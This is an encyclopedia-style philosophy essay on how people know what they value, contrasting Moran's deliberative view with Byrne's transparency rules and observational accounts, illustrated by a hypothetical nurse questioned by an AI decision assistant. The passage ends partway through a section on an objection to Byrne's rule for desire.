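# Deliberative and observational self-knowledge of what one values

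## What it means to value something, and two questions about one's own values

Self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of their own mind: what they believe, want, feel and care about. Philosophers disagree about how people come to know their own values. On the deliberative view, also called agentialism, a person answers the question "What do you value?" by deciding what to care about, and the answer expresses a commitment. On the observational view, a person finds out what they value from evidence, such as their feelings, passing thoughts and past conduct, and can be wrong about it, as they can about other matters of fact. The disagreement has practical consequences because doctors, employers, pollsters and now AI systems ask people what they value and act on the answers.

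In a hypothetical case, a nurse who has worked on hospital wards for eleven years is offered a management post with better pay and almost no patient contact. She discusses it with an AI assistant that helps people think through decisions, and it asks whether she values patient care more than income. She immediately says yes. But the assistant also has her work record, which shows that she has changed jobs three times, each time for more money and fewer hours with patients. She accepts overtime when it pays the premium rate and declines it when it doesn't, however short-staffed the ward is. Whether this record shows that her answer was wrong depends on what valuing is and on which question she thought she was answering.

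### Valuing and its neighbours

To value something is to care about it in a lasting way that shapes what one does, what one feels and what one treats as a reason. Wanting is different and often briefer. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm adapts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, making her a smoker whose craving moves her to smoke although she "really" wants to quit. She wants the cigarette but doesn't value smoking.

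Preferring means ranking one option above another, and a person can have a stable ranking of things they hardly care about. A traveller may choose the aisle seat over the window seat on every flight and feel nothing when the airline assigns the window. Conversely, a mother can value both her children without ranking them. The assistant asked the nurse for a comparison ("more than income"), so she may value her patients deeply and still not know the answer.

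A person can also judge a thing valuable without valuing it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir in which someone judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable literature but has no emotional investment in them and no urge to read one. This need not be irrational, because people have limited time and capacity for feeling but can in principle judge any number of things to be good.

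The converse, that a person can value something without believing it worthwhile, is more contentious, and it is what Kubala mainly wants to establish. Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final, all without embarrassment. He has come to value football before noticing that he does, and when someone points this out he may still deny that football is a worthy pursuit. An objector could reply that Rafael must hold some unspoken belief that football is good. Kubala answers that the only grounds for crediting him with that belief are his new feelings and habits, so even the objector has to start from those. Another possibility is that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament and not football itself, and Kubala proposes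 watching what he does once the tournament is over. If this is right, a person could report their opinions about what is worthwhile with complete honesty and still leave out some of what they value.

### Three accounts of valuing

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) holds that values are, roughly, whatever we would value under ideal conditions, so the attitude of valuing has to be explained first. He defines valuing as "just desiring to desire" (quoted in Jahn and Beck, 2023, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*). On this definition, a smoker who desires a cigarette but doesn't want to have that desire doesn't value smoking, while someone who has no appetite for exercise but wishes they had one does value exercise.

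On Frankfurt's account, someone who cares about a thing identifies with it and so becomes "vulnerable to losses and susceptible to benefits" as the thing does badly or well (quoted in Quassim Cassam's *Knowing Yourself*). Frankfurt also tied caring to the will. In the later version, as Helm reports it, to care about something is to endorse one's desire for it with a higher-order desire (a desire about one's desires) and to be satisfied with that endorsement. Helm thinks this is neither sufficient nor necessary for caring. A person can want, without inner resistance, to be moved to help the victims of a distant famine and still not care about them. A spurned parent can wish he cared less about his child and go on caring. The famine example also looks like a problem for Lewis, since the person in it wants to want to help.

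Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, treats valuing as a bundle of attitudes and dispositions (a disposition is a standing tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions). The bundle normally includes:

- a belief that the thing is valuable;
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
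- a disposition to treat facts about the thing as reasons when deciding what to do.

In Kubala's example, an opera lover thinks opera is worthwhile, is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, finds the disappointment fitting, and gives opera some priority when making plans. Samuel Scheffler said in the 3:AM interview *Death afterlife justice and value* that this rules out the view that valuing is simply a kind of desiring or believing. If Kubala's example of Rafael works, the other attitudes can amount to valuing even without the belief that the thing is worthwhile.

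The three accounts have different implications for an example of Helm's. Martin, a corporate executive, misses his son's school play and his daughter's soccer games. He can see, intellectually, that he and his children are losing something, but he feels no great loss and finds time at home a chore. So he resolves to come to care about his family's interests. On Lewis's definition, Martin seems to value family life already, since he wants to want it. By Frankfurt's test of vulnerability, he doesn't yet, because missing the games doesn't hurt him. On Scheffler's account, he has something like the belief but lacks much of the rest. Helm thinks Martin does not yet care. On Helm's view, caring is a consistent pattern of emotions and desires with a single focus: fear when the thing is under threat, hope when it may go well, and anger at whoever gets in the way. Martin's resolution can start him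 towards that pattern, but developing it will take a good deal of effort, and the feelings may not follow.

The choice of account therefore matters for self-knowledge. The more valuing consists in judgement rather than in feeling and habit, the more a person can settle what he values by deliberating instead of having to find it out. If valuing time with his children were mainly a matter of judging that time worthwhile, Martin could settle whether he values it by thinking about the children. To the extent that valuing consists in feeling and habit, he would do better to notice whether he is sorry when a meeting runs late on the evening of the play.

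However, the accounts don't divide neatly along this line. Cassam doubts that a person can simply decide what to desire to desire. The British Labour politician Tony Benn once asked in his diary, "Am I a socialist?" If Lewis is right about valuing, Benn needed to know, among other things, whether he desired to desire things like equality and social justice. Cassam thinks this is hard to know and requires Benn to interpret his own patterns of desire and thought. Jahn and Beck note that defining valuing purely by dispositions encourages people to examine themselves, since someone can sincerely claim to value something without having the dispositions.

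Scheffler's own method involves a fair amount of finding out what people value, by inferring it from imagined reactions. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan and that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He conjectures that most people would react with profound dismay, and infers that they value things other than their own experiences. He grants that guesses about how one would react in so strange a situation may be unreliable.

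### "I don't know what I want"

An account of valuing describes what there is to know, but not what a person is asking when they wonder about their own values. Ordinary language is ambiguous here. The philosopher Richard Moran points out that "I don't know what I want" can express either indecision or ignorance. Carruthers (2015), in a review of Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, especially associates the deliberative view with Moran.

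Suppose someone choosing between two flats says, "I don't know what I want." Most likely they are undecided. Their desire is still indefinite, so a closer look inward would not reveal a settled one. They will end the uncertainty by thinking about rent, light and the walk to work until they want one of the flats. Moran calls the question they face, "What am I to want here?", deliberative. They answer it by making a decision or commitment.

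Suppose someone keeps turning down promotions they say they would like, and can't explain why. When they say "I don't know what I want", they may have a definite desire, perhaps a repressed one, and not know what it is. Their question, "What is it that I do want?", is theoretical because they answer it by discovering a desire they had before they asked.

Not knowing what one feels can also mean two things. A man who notices that he is awkward around an acquaintance, and then that he minds seeing her with other people, may be trying to identify what he feels. A woman with mixed reactions to last night's quarrel may say she doesn't know how she feels about it and mean that she hasn't yet worked out what to feel. But people who don't know what they intend are rarely ignorant of an intention they already have. Someone who doesn't know what they are going to wear today, for example, has almost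 always just not decided.

Deliberation of this kind is more than appraisal because it ends in an attitude the person now has. A person can conclude that someone else's desires, or their own from ten years ago, were foolish without forming a new desire. The merits of the flats, rather than convenience, settle the deliberative question. Martin's case shows how different the two questions can be. He already knows, more or less, the answer to the theoretical question of what he cares about, and he doesn't like it. His resolution is an attempt to answer the deliberative question.

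### Avowal, attribution and authority

The two questions call for two kinds of answer, avowals and attributions. An avowal is a statement of one's own attitude that also commits the speaker to it. An attribution is a statement, based on evidence, that someone has an attitude. People can make attributions about themselves, but doing so doesn't commit them to the attitude. "I care about my patients" could be either an avowal or an attribution, while "Apparently I care about money more than I thought" is hard to hear as an avowal.

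Suppose the nurse's yes was an attribution, a report of how she is. Then the overtime and the job moves count as evidence against it, and she may be mistaken. If it was an avowal, she has made a commitment, in the sense of an attitude that she and others can fault her for not living up to. Her overtime and job moves are then grounds for reproach or a change of course, but they don't show that she spoke falsely. There is presumably a limit, since if patient care never showed in anything she did or felt, she would fail both Frankfurt's test and Scheffler's, whatever she avowed.

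People ordinarily grant one another first-person authority, which means they give a person's statements about their own mind a special standing over anyone else's. If a nurse says she believes the pharmacy closes at six, others accept that she believes it without looking for further evidence. One explanation is that she has better access to her own mind than other people do. Another is that it is up to her to make up her mind about what she believes. Either explanation could hold without the other, and it isn't obvious that either extends from beliefs to values.

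Cassam's distinction between trivial and substantial self-knowledge gives one reason for doubt. An example of trivial self-knowledge is knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. Substantial self-knowledge is knowledge of one's character, values, emotions or abilities. It takes effort, it can easily go wrong, and it affects a person's picture of who they are, so they may have motives for getting it wrong. Carruthers says everyone accepts that substantial self-knowledge rests on evidence. That is surely right about abilities. The nurse can't acquire steady hands by concluding that steady hands would be good to have. Values are a harder case, because thinking about her patients and what they need might change how much she cares about them. A defender of the deliberative view would not concede that she can learn what she values only by observing herself.

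The distinction is also one of degree. Cassam allows that a parent may need neither inference nor effort to know that she loves her child, and the nurse may know just as easily that her patients matter to her. Whether they matter more than income is much less obvious, and her record doesn't settle it as quickly as it first seems to, because she may have debts or a father in a care home. On Kubala's test, a person values something only as a means if they would give it up without a sense of loss when they could get what it provides some other way. If the nurse's debts vanished and she immediately returned to bedside nursing on lower pay, her years of premium-rate overtime would be weak evidence that she had ever valued income more than her patients.

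## The deliberative view: knowing one's values by settling what to care about

Richard Moran gave the deliberative view its fullest statement in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). The book starts from two facts about how people speak of their own minds, which Moran sets side by side in his summary, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004). People can usually say what they believe, want or intend without consulting any evidence about themselves, and this seems to add to the authority of what they say. This is odd, because if one of the nurse's colleagues said that she cared about her patients but admitted that he had no evidence, his word would count for very little. The nurse hasn't consulted any evidence either, yet her word counts for more. Moran explains the difference by saying that it is up to her to make up her mind about what to care about, and her colleague can't do it for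 her.

### Answering from reasons

Belief is the simplest case. Suppose someone asks an expert on international affairs whether she thinks there will be a third world war. She considers alliances, weapons and grievances rather than looking inward, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. The philosophers Roy Edgley and Gareth Evans both noticed this feature, usually called transparency, in which a person answers a question about their own attitude by considering what the attitude is about.

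Whether a war will come and whether the expert believes it will are different questions, since a war may come that she never expected. So it can seem puzzling that she can answer the second by considering the first. Moran replies, most plainly in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), that if she is entitled to assume that her reasons for and against expecting a war determine what she believes about it, then weighing those reasons is a legitimate way to find out what she believes. She makes that assumption whenever she deliberates. If she weighed the evidence and then waited to see what she would end up believing, it would be hard to say what the weighing was for.

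Moran extends the pattern to desires and other attitudes. Applied to the nurse and the AI assistant, it would go like this:

1. The assistant asks what she values, which on its face is a theoretical question about her psychology.
2. She defers that question to a deliberative one: what is she to care about here?
3. She answers from reasons that concern patients, money and the people who depend on her, without treating her own past behaviour as evidence of the answer.
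4. If the deliberation works, her conclusion is itself the attitude.
5. When she states the conclusion, she therefore also reports her attitude truly, and the report is an avowal, because it commits her.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. In *Replies to Critics* (2007), Moran imagines deliberating and concluding that, on balance, he doesn't want to tell a friend what a reader said about the friend's manuscript. He doesn't then have to make himself want what he has concluded he wants. If he had been working out what his sister should want, he would still have to persuade her. Moran compares two ways a person might move an arm. Ordinarily she just raises it. If the arm is paralysed, she has to lift it with her other hand and watch what she is doing, as she would with someone else's arm.

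The step doesn't work for every desire. Hunger and exhaustion simply come over people, but wanting to change jobs depends on beliefs about what makes the new job better. If someone learns that the new job involves even more heavy lifting in a more toxic workplace, they lose their justification for wanting it and normally stop wanting it. Moran calls such desires "judgment-sensitive" and thinks most of the desires people act on are of this kind.

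The deliberative view doesn't imply that people can choose their desires at will. Moran's example is a man who concludes that he wants to put off a trip to Isfahan until he can stay longer than a week. If that reason no longer held, he couldn't keep the desire just by deciding to. He might keep it with drugs, training or the help of friends, but then he would be as passive towards the desire as he is towards the pain when he pinches himself. He would have produced the desire, but it wouldn't express his view of what is worth doing.

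The philosopher Jane Heal objected that Moran exaggerates how much people make up their minds, since many factors entirely beyond our control form our minds. Moran agrees that few beliefs come from explicit reasoning and that many never become conscious. He says he needs to claim only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion on the basis of reasons. That seems a fair reply, but it leaves open how often people form any particular kind of attitude this way, and for values the proportion matters a good deal.

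Moran treats belief differently from other attitudes. To believe something is to take it to be true, so someone who asks what they believe can hardly avoid asking what is true. But a man may wonder whether he resents his brother, and separately whether his brother has done anything to deserve it, and logic doesn't guarantee that the answers will agree. For attitudes other than belief, Moran describes this agreement as a kind of normative ideal, which people ought to meet but often don't, and in his replies he calls it an achievement. His view therefore allows the nurse's conclusion about what deserves her care to differ from what she cares about, but it implies that if they differ, something has gone wrong with her and not just with her information. This leaves open whether looking outward can reveal desires and values, even in people with nothing wrong with them.

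### Immediacy, endorsement and what others may expect

Moran thinks philosophers have often conflated two features that go together in ordinary self-knowledge, immediacy and endorsement. Immediacy means that a person can say what they think without relying on observation, inference or evidence about their behaviour. Endorsement means that in saying what they think, they also take a stand on the matter. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that people say "I hope you'll come" and don't say "I believe I hope you'll come." A guest who received the second invitation would feel slighted, even if the host added that he was quite certain he hoped so. The guest wants the host to express the hope, and even a well-founded description of the host's state of mind doesn't do that.

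The distinction affects how we understand first-person authority. Moran criticises a view he finds in Crispin Wright and Richard Rorty, that this authority is roughly a social permission: we let people say what is on their minds without evidence and are reluctant to challenge them. Moran thinks this leaves out half of the practice, because we also expect people to be able to say what they think without evidence. Suppose a ward sister asks the nurse whether she cares what happens to the patient in bed four, and the nurse offers to check her overtime records. The sister would think that the nurse was ill, joking or avoiding the question. Moran suggests that the authority may rest less on the idea that people always know best what they think than on the idea that what they think is their business.

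On this account, the nurse's authority comes with obligations. An avowal doesn't rest on evidence but is still accountable to it. Moran says that if someone is known to vacillate, and other people's interests depend on what that person really believes, others may demand that they consider their whole record of inconstancy before announcing their view so confidently. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) influenced much of this account, discussed a man who says he is going to bed at midnight and is told that he never keeps such resolutions. The reply doesn't contradict him in the way that "I'm going to stop you" would, but Moran adds that he can't very well answer, "True enough, I never do, but I'm going to bed at midnight."

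The expectation is easier to defend for beliefs and intentions than for values. A person who looks back over twenty years and says, "I must care about status more than I thought", doesn't sound defective, and may even sound unusually honest. Moran doesn't have to deny this, since he grants that people learn plenty about their attitudes in ways other than avowal. He claims that something is wrong if she can only attribute the attitude to herself. She should also be able to say whether status is worth caring about, and her answer should make some difference to how much she cares.

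### Perfect knowledge of one's own symptoms

Moran supports this claim with the case of a woman in psychoanalysis. She and her analyst have gathered a good deal of evidence that she feels betrayed by someone in her life, and she accepts that she does. Yet when she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she concludes that they didn't, or she can't decide. She can report the feeling on the basis of the evidence, but she can't endorse it as her own view of what the person did.

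An obvious diagnosis is that her knowledge is second-rate, so Moran improves it. He lets her evidence include dreams, passing thoughts and associations as well as behaviour. Then he supposes that she no longer needs to interpret anything, because the truth about her attitudes simply strikes her, as though she could read her own mind by telepathy. He makes her reports invariably accurate and gives her sole access to the facts. If self-knowledge were only a matter of having very good access to one's own mind, she would now have everything anyone could want. But if someone pointed out that nobody had betrayed her, she could reply that this was quite true and ask what it had to do with the psychological question of how she feels. Moran thinks that such a person would remain, in one sense, opaque to herself. (He also argues that nobody could take this attitude towards the whole of their mind at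 once.)

Moran thinks that her having to learn of her sense of betrayal from evidence is more than an inconvenience, because it is a sign that something is wrong with the feeling itself. If she can't learn of it by thinking about the person who supposedly betrayed her, then her view of that person probably isn't what sustains it. The feeling would survive the discovery that the person was innocent. It has become a kind of fixation, cut off from the considerations that would normally correct it.

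Colin McGinn defends a more familiar account of why self-knowledge matters to rationality, on which people must be aware of their beliefs to notice and correct conflicts among them. Moran thinks this account requires too much awareness, and the wrong kind. He imagines that he knows he has switched off his telephone's ringer, but then the telephone rings and he picks it up. His beliefs change without his supervising them. And when people do deliberate, being aware of a belief isn't enough, since a manipulator needs to be aware of his victim's beliefs too. The woman in analysis lacks the ability to change how she feels by reconsidering whether anyone betrayed her.

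One can accept all this and still doubt that she lacks knowledge. A defender of the observational view might say that she knows exactly what she feels, and that her feelings not following her judgement is a separate problem. Moran can reply that in ordinary speech a person who "knows her own mind" has more than correct information about it, but that may be a point about the idiom. Alan Thomas raises a related worry in *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*. He finds only a "loose fit" between two of Moran's explanations of self-knowledge, though he agrees that being unable to avow one's own states of mind would be an ethically damaging defect. The example is strong evidence that endorsement matters and that accuracy can't replace it, but weaker evidence that a person who can't endorse an attitude doesn't fully know she has it.

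### The gambler who knows his record

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. The next time he comes near the gaming tables, he looks to his resolution for protection and finds only "a memory of an idea, a memory of a feeling". He had thought it was a real barrier between himself and gambling, but now it doesn't seem to hold him back.

Other people can count on the gambler's resolution to keep him from gambling. His wife may reasonably rely on it when she plans the household budget, even if she thinks he made it for silly reasons. The gambler can't rely on it in that way, because it exists only as long as he stands by it. If he needs to check how strong his resolution is before he can be confident of staying away, he shows that he hasn't quite decided, which makes the resolution poor evidence of what he will do. On Moran's reading, any predictive value the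 resolution has comes from his grasp of the reasons for quitting, and he has stopped thinking about those.

This doesn't mean the gambler should ignore his record. Moran describes two evasions, both examples of what Sartre called bad faith. The gambler may tell his wife not to worry about the past because he hereby renounces it. Or he may tell her that whether he disappoints her again is an empirical question, that she knows the probabilities as well as he does, and that she should plan accordingly. The second speech is more insidious because it sounds candid. In Moran's account, the attitude behind it grows when a man tells himself that he is bound to lapse sooner or later, so he had better do it tonight, in a controlled way. The lapse then becomes further evidence that he is bound to lapse. As his predictions keep coming true and his decisions keep failing, he comes to regard prediction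 as the only realistic way to think about himself.

Moran accepts that a person can use evidence about herself responsibly, though some readers took him to be saying that looking at oneself from the outside is always an abdication of responsibility. He grants Heal's counterexample, in which others have asked a person to take on a burdensome task, and she thinks about her shame at an earlier failure to judge whether they can trust her with this one. But a person can't tell from deliberation alone, or from self-observation alone, when it has gone wrong. The gambler can't tell just by deliberating that his resolutions have become a sham, or just by predicting what he will do that his realism has become an excuse.

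The nurse could go wrong in the same two ways. She might look at her three job moves, conclude that she is someone who puts pay first, and take the management post for that reason, treating a prediction about herself as a decision. Or she might insist that patients come first and ignore the job moves. But the gambler has formed an intention, which a person can do in an afternoon, while valuing something lasts and involves feeling as well as resolve. His example therefore applies to the nurse's values only to the extent that valuing is a commitment, and much of her record may be evidence about the other things valuing involves.

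### Tossing the coin twice

In Moran's coin example, someone can't decide whether to take a job, so he resolves to toss a coin and take the job if it comes up heads. It comes up heads, but then he wonders whether he really wants to be bound by the result and decides to toss again to make sure.

The second toss is pointless. If he is committed to the first result, he already knows what he is going to do. If he isn't, he presumably has some reason for backing out, such as the commute or the prospective boss, and he ought to be thinking about that. He also now has good evidence that he doesn't abide by coin tosses, so it isn't clear how he could bind himself to the next one. He has undone the decision, though he may feel that he is being careful, like a chemist repeating a measurement.

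People often say that the point of tossing a coin is to discover, from one's relief or dismay, what one wanted all along. Moran replies that this works only if the person at least half believes that the result commits him, because otherwise he won't vividly imagine living with it. If he is dismayed at having to take a job, say, he is attending to the job and everything he dislikes about it. So the discovery still depends on a commitment and comes from thinking about the thing he is choosing.

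One objection is that the first toss was as empty as the second, because the man always knew he was free to go back on the coin. Moran replies that knowing one is free to back out is different from having a reason to think one will. The man had no such reason until after the first toss.

The same thing can happen with beliefs. If someone who believes that it is raining starts to treat her belief as evidence about the weather, she has for the moment stopped being convinced. Presumably it could happen with values too. If the assistant asked the nurse every morning whether she still puts her patients first, and she came to treat each answer as one more reading to average with the others, her answers would gradually stop being avowals. But second thoughts can still be part of deliberation, as when a person sleeps on a decision and goes over the reasons again in the morning.

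### Hampshire, Burge and Korsgaard

Moran drew largely on the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire for the idea that people know their desires because they form them. Hampshire held that some desires are "thought-dependent", meaning that they rest on beliefs the person could state, and that they would change if those beliefs changed. As Iris Murdoch summarises him in *The Darkness of Practical Reason*, we formulate such desires in the light of our beliefs, as the person choosing between two flats does, rather than discovering them by observation.

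In a 1965 lecture, *Freedom of Mind* (1967), Hampshire also claimed that however much experimenters learn about the previously unknown causes of a man's beliefs, what he believes and what he aims at will remain up to him to decide in the light of argument. Suppose the nurse learns that she became devoted to patients because her mother was a nurse and praised her for it. This may be true and interesting, but she still has to decide whether patients deserve her devotion. Hampshire's claim helps defend the deliberative view, to some extent, against the idea that a good enough psychology would make it obsolete.

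Tyler Burge, an American philosopher of mind, bases his argument on critical reasoning, in which a person is aware of their reasons as reasons. Checking whether one's grounds for a conclusion are any good would make no sense if one didn't know what those grounds were. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains, Burge uses this to support an entitlement to self-knowledge that people have by default, without having to argue for it. His argument doesn't depend on a particular account of how people know their minds, which makes it harder to attack than Moran's, but it also seems to support less knowledge of one's values. It covers the considerations the nurse is using when she thinks about the management post, but it doesn't obviously cover a concern that shows up only in her moods.

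Christine Korsgaard connects reflection with identity. Her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) start from the human ability to attend to one's own mental activities. A person who notices an impulse to believe or to act can step back from it and question it, and then has to decide whether it gives her a reason. Thomas Nagel, who discusses the passage in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, stresses that this problem requires freedom as well as awareness. Korsgaard thinks a person needs some practical conception of who she is to answer it. Brown (2013) reports that, for Korsgaard, someone's idea of what she ought to do is also an idea of who she is. If that is right, the nurse who asks what to care about is also asking whether she still sees herself as a nurse.

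Moran shares much of this view but thinks the image of stepping back needs more explanation, because a person can step back from anybody's impulses. She can disapprove of her neighbour's desires, but she can't change them merely by disapproving. When she questions her own belief, however, she thereby stops using it as a premise, and its role in her thinking changes at once. Moran's example is someone who always goes to the sea in summer and asks whether this habit is a reason to go again or to try the mountains. Nobody else can decide how the habit will count in that person's deliberation.

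### Boyle on reflection

The nurse said yes immediately, without noticeable deliberation, and most people probably answer questions about their values the same way. Among philosophers on the deliberative side, Matthew Boyle has done the most to explain how people know attitudes they settled long ago.

In *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011), Boyle contrasts two ways of explaining transparency. On Alex Byrne's inferential explanation, a person moves from a fact about the world, such as that it is raining, to the conclusion that she believes it is raining. Boyle calls this inference "mad" because the rain is no evidence about what she believes, since it often rains without people knowing it. Byrne could have her start instead from the fact that she represents it as raining, but the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) points out that this would make the account circular, because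 she would already have to know what she believes.

Boyle instead looks at the nature of the attitudes themselves. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, by Roessler, gives a sympathetic account of his view. Suppose an expert on international affairs explains that she judges a war to be coming, that her judgements usually express her beliefs, and that she therefore probably believes a war is coming. Boyle says he would respond to such a report by demanding "to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". He thinks it is a mistake to suppose that people need some means of access to their own beliefs. In his view, a rational creature's beliefs and desires are answers to questions it can understand and consider, and one answers a question self-consciously. An expert who has settled whether war is coming is therefore already implicitly aware of what she believes about it.

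Boyle's book *Transparency and reflection* (2024) develops this idea of implicit awareness, which he takes from Sartre. A man absorbed in counting his cigarettes isn't thinking about himself, but if asked what he is doing, he will say at once that he is counting them. He has put into words something he was aware of all along, and doesn't seem to have found anything out. Boyle thinks this is what reflection is. Kraus (2024) argues in *Pre-reflective Self-Consciousness as the Form of Reflexivity* that much the same idea is already in Kant. If this idea carries over to values, the nurse's quick yes could have made explicit a concern that was already guiding how she thinks about her work, rather than being a fresh decision or a report of something she had observed.

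Boyle holds that someone can be implicitly aware of believing something without having the concept of belief. Roessler objects that nobody can know *that* they believe something without that concept. So the implicit awareness doesn't yet seem to amount to knowledge of the belief, and it begins to look like a basis from which people acquire the knowledge, which is the kind of explanation Boyle set out to replace. Roessler proposes a more modest account, on which saying that the man was implicitly aware of counting just means that he could have said what he was doing, without observing himself, because he had the relevant concepts and nothing was stopping him.

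Sometimes, however, something does stop people. Roessler notes that a person may have only a vague sense of an intention they formed out of habit, and that they may not want to think about it. Both problems seem at least as likely to arise with values. A nurse who dislikes thinking of herself as mercenary has a motive to describe her concerns in one way rather than another. She may then give a sincere and immediate answer that makes explicit only the part of her concern she is comfortable with.

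### How much of valuing is up to a person

Boyle also distinguishes knowledge of oneself as an agent from knowledge of oneself as a patient, in the old sense of someone to whom things happen. Valuing seems to involve both. Treating a patient's comfort as a reason to stay late is something the nurse does. Any dread she feels before a shift is closer to something that happens to her, although it too can respond to what she thinks.

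Josep Corbí and Josep Prades both object that Moran makes people too rationalistic, and Corbí adds that he leaves the passions outside the self, as obstacles for the will to overcome. In reply, Moran concedes that people don't have first-person authority over all their attitudes, and that a person may need indirect means to change one, as a smoker may need more than her decision to quit. He sees nothing wrong with using such means, but says that a person who is using them can't speak with first-person authority about the attitude, because she has to wait and see what her efforts produce.

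That fits Martin rather well. He is the executive who has resolved to come to care about his family. He can already avow that resolution, and he can say, on the basis of reasons, that time with his children is worth having. But if he has to arrange evenings at home and see whether they begin to matter to him, by Moran's own standard he can't yet avow that he values them.

Moran also replies that his critics have too narrow a picture of reason. A dancer following the music is using her reason, because she is trying to get something right and can correct herself when she loses it. Similarly, a person may have to let a passion carry her along for a while to see what sense there is in it. He contrasts this with taking a pill and waiting for it to work, which requires no attention or understanding. This broader picture makes the deliberative view a much more believable account of how people come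 to care about things, but it also brings it closer to the observational view. Someone who lets herself be drawn into a new kind of nursing for six months, and pays attention to what moves her there, is responding to reasons she couldn't have stated at the start. She is also finding out something about herself, and it would be hard to say when during those months she made up her mind.

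## Answering questions about one's values by looking at the world

Moran thinks people can learn about their attitudes by considering the world because they make up their minds as they do so. But someone could use this method without accepting his explanation. People's attitudes may simply tend to match what they think of the world. Considering the world would then be a good way for people to find out what they value, even if they never made up their minds by doing it. How well the method works depends on which question about the world replaces the question about oneself, and on how often the two have the same answer.

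### The procedure for belief

Gareth Evans described this procedure, the transparency method, in a short passage of *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He writes that he gets into a position to say whether he believes a claim, p, by using "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p". Neta quotes the passage in full in *The Puzzle of Transparency*. The expert on international affairs answers "Do I believe there will be a third world war?" by answering "Will there be one?" If her answer is yes, she says she believes there will be a war. If she can't tell, she says she doesn't believe it, though she doesn't believe the opposite either.

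Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule doesn't work for finding out what other people believe, since a man can't conclude that his colleague believes there is a coin in his pocket just because there is one. In his own case the rule can hardly go wrong, because anyone who reasons from "it is raining" already believes that it is raining. If he sees a colleague come in with a wet umbrella and concludes that it is raining, he will be right that he believes this even if the rain stopped an hour ago.

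Byrne thinks the rule explains why people are more likely to be right about their own minds than about other people's, and why they can learn about their own minds in a way that nobody else can. These two features of self-knowledge are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. For example, an anxious person may have her own way of telling that she is anxious and still be rather bad at it. The explanation is also economical, since it requires only ordinary reasoning about the world, not an inner sense that scans the mind.

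Byrne argues for extending the method beyond belief. If people knew their beliefs by reasoning but their sensations by an inner scanner, we should expect to meet some whose scanner had broken and who said things like "I probably have an itch, since I just caught myself scratching". We never seem to meet such people, so Byrne concludes that one general capacity underlies all self-knowledge. If he is right, people should also be able to learn what they desire, and presumably what they value, by answering a suitable question about the world.

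| Attitude | Replacement question | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: "Do I believe there will be a war?" | Will there be a war? | The person may form a new belief while answering. |
| Desire: "Do I want to go cycling?" | Is going cycling desirable? | People can think an option good without wanting it, and want what they think bad. |
| Valuing: "Do I value patient care?" | Is patient care valuable? | People value only some of what they judge valuable, and not in proportion to its worth. |
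| Valuing, with a repair | Is patient care worth caring about for me? | The answer may depend on facts about the person's own feelings. |

### Byrne's rule for desire

For desire, the replacement question can't be about what is true, because people often want things to be different from how they are. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, suggests that someone who wonders whether he wants a third world war can ask instead whether one would be desirable.

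Byrne reaches a similar question by trial and error. A companion asks whether he would like to eat at a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant over the road. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, decides that the Indian restaurant is the best option, and says that he wants to go there. So perhaps the rule is to conclude that one wants to do whatever is the best option. But Byrne may also want to go to the sushi bar, which he thinks would be delightful though slightly less good. And if he dislikes both cuisines and finds his companion tedious, but the companion will refuse to publish his poetry unless he comes to dinner, then going is the best option even though he doesn't want to go.

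Both problems seem to disappear if "best" is replaced with "desirable", in the dictionary sense of pleasant, choice or excellent. The sushi bar counts as desirable even though it isn't the best option, and the dinner with the bore doesn't, even though it is the best. Byrne's final rule is that one should believe one wants to do something if doing it is a desirable option.

One worry is that the rule is circular, because a person might have to know what she wants before she can tell what is desirable. Byrne replies that people rarely treat their desires as considerations in favour of an option. For example, when he wonders whether to join a philosophical discussion in the department lounge, he asks himself whether the others will applaud him or whether he will make a terrible mistake, not whether he wants to join in.

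The rule describes an inference from a premise about an option to a conclusion about oneself, and it doesn't depend on agentialism. Byrne allows that a person sometimes forms a new desire while thinking about where to eat, but the rule also applies if she has wanted to go to the Indian restaurant for weeks. It requires only that her desires usually match what she finds desirable, not that she commit herself to the desire or be able to form desires for reasons. Byrne leaves open whether they match as a matter of fact or because of what desire or rationality is. So someone who holds the observational view could accept the whole account and treat her evaluation of the sushi bar as one more piece of evidence about what she wants, though an unusual one because it isn't about her.

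Neta doubts that inferences of this kind can explain everything we seem to learn about ourselves by looking outward. A person who is asked *why* she believes a war is coming will say what indicates that one is. But she can't safely infer "I believe it because of the troop movements" from "the troop movements indicate it". She may think that other evidence cancels out the troop movements, or that they are too weak as evidence to justify a belief. The difficulty seems at least as serious for values. If someone asks the nurse why she values patient care, she will probably list what is good about it, but those things may not be why she stays on the ward.

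### Ashwell's objection

Byrne himself describes a case in which the rule would give the wrong result. He is lying miserably on the sofa and knows that a bike ride by the river would be desirable, since the sun is out and the exercise would cheer him up. But he knows that he doesn't want to go. To explain why he doesn't conclude that he does, Byrne adds an exception to the rule. A person won't draw the conclusion if he believes that he intends to do something incompatible with the desirable option, and that this other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. Byrne intends to stay on the sofa but thinks that staying is neither desirable nor better overall, so he doesn't conclude that he wants to cycle.

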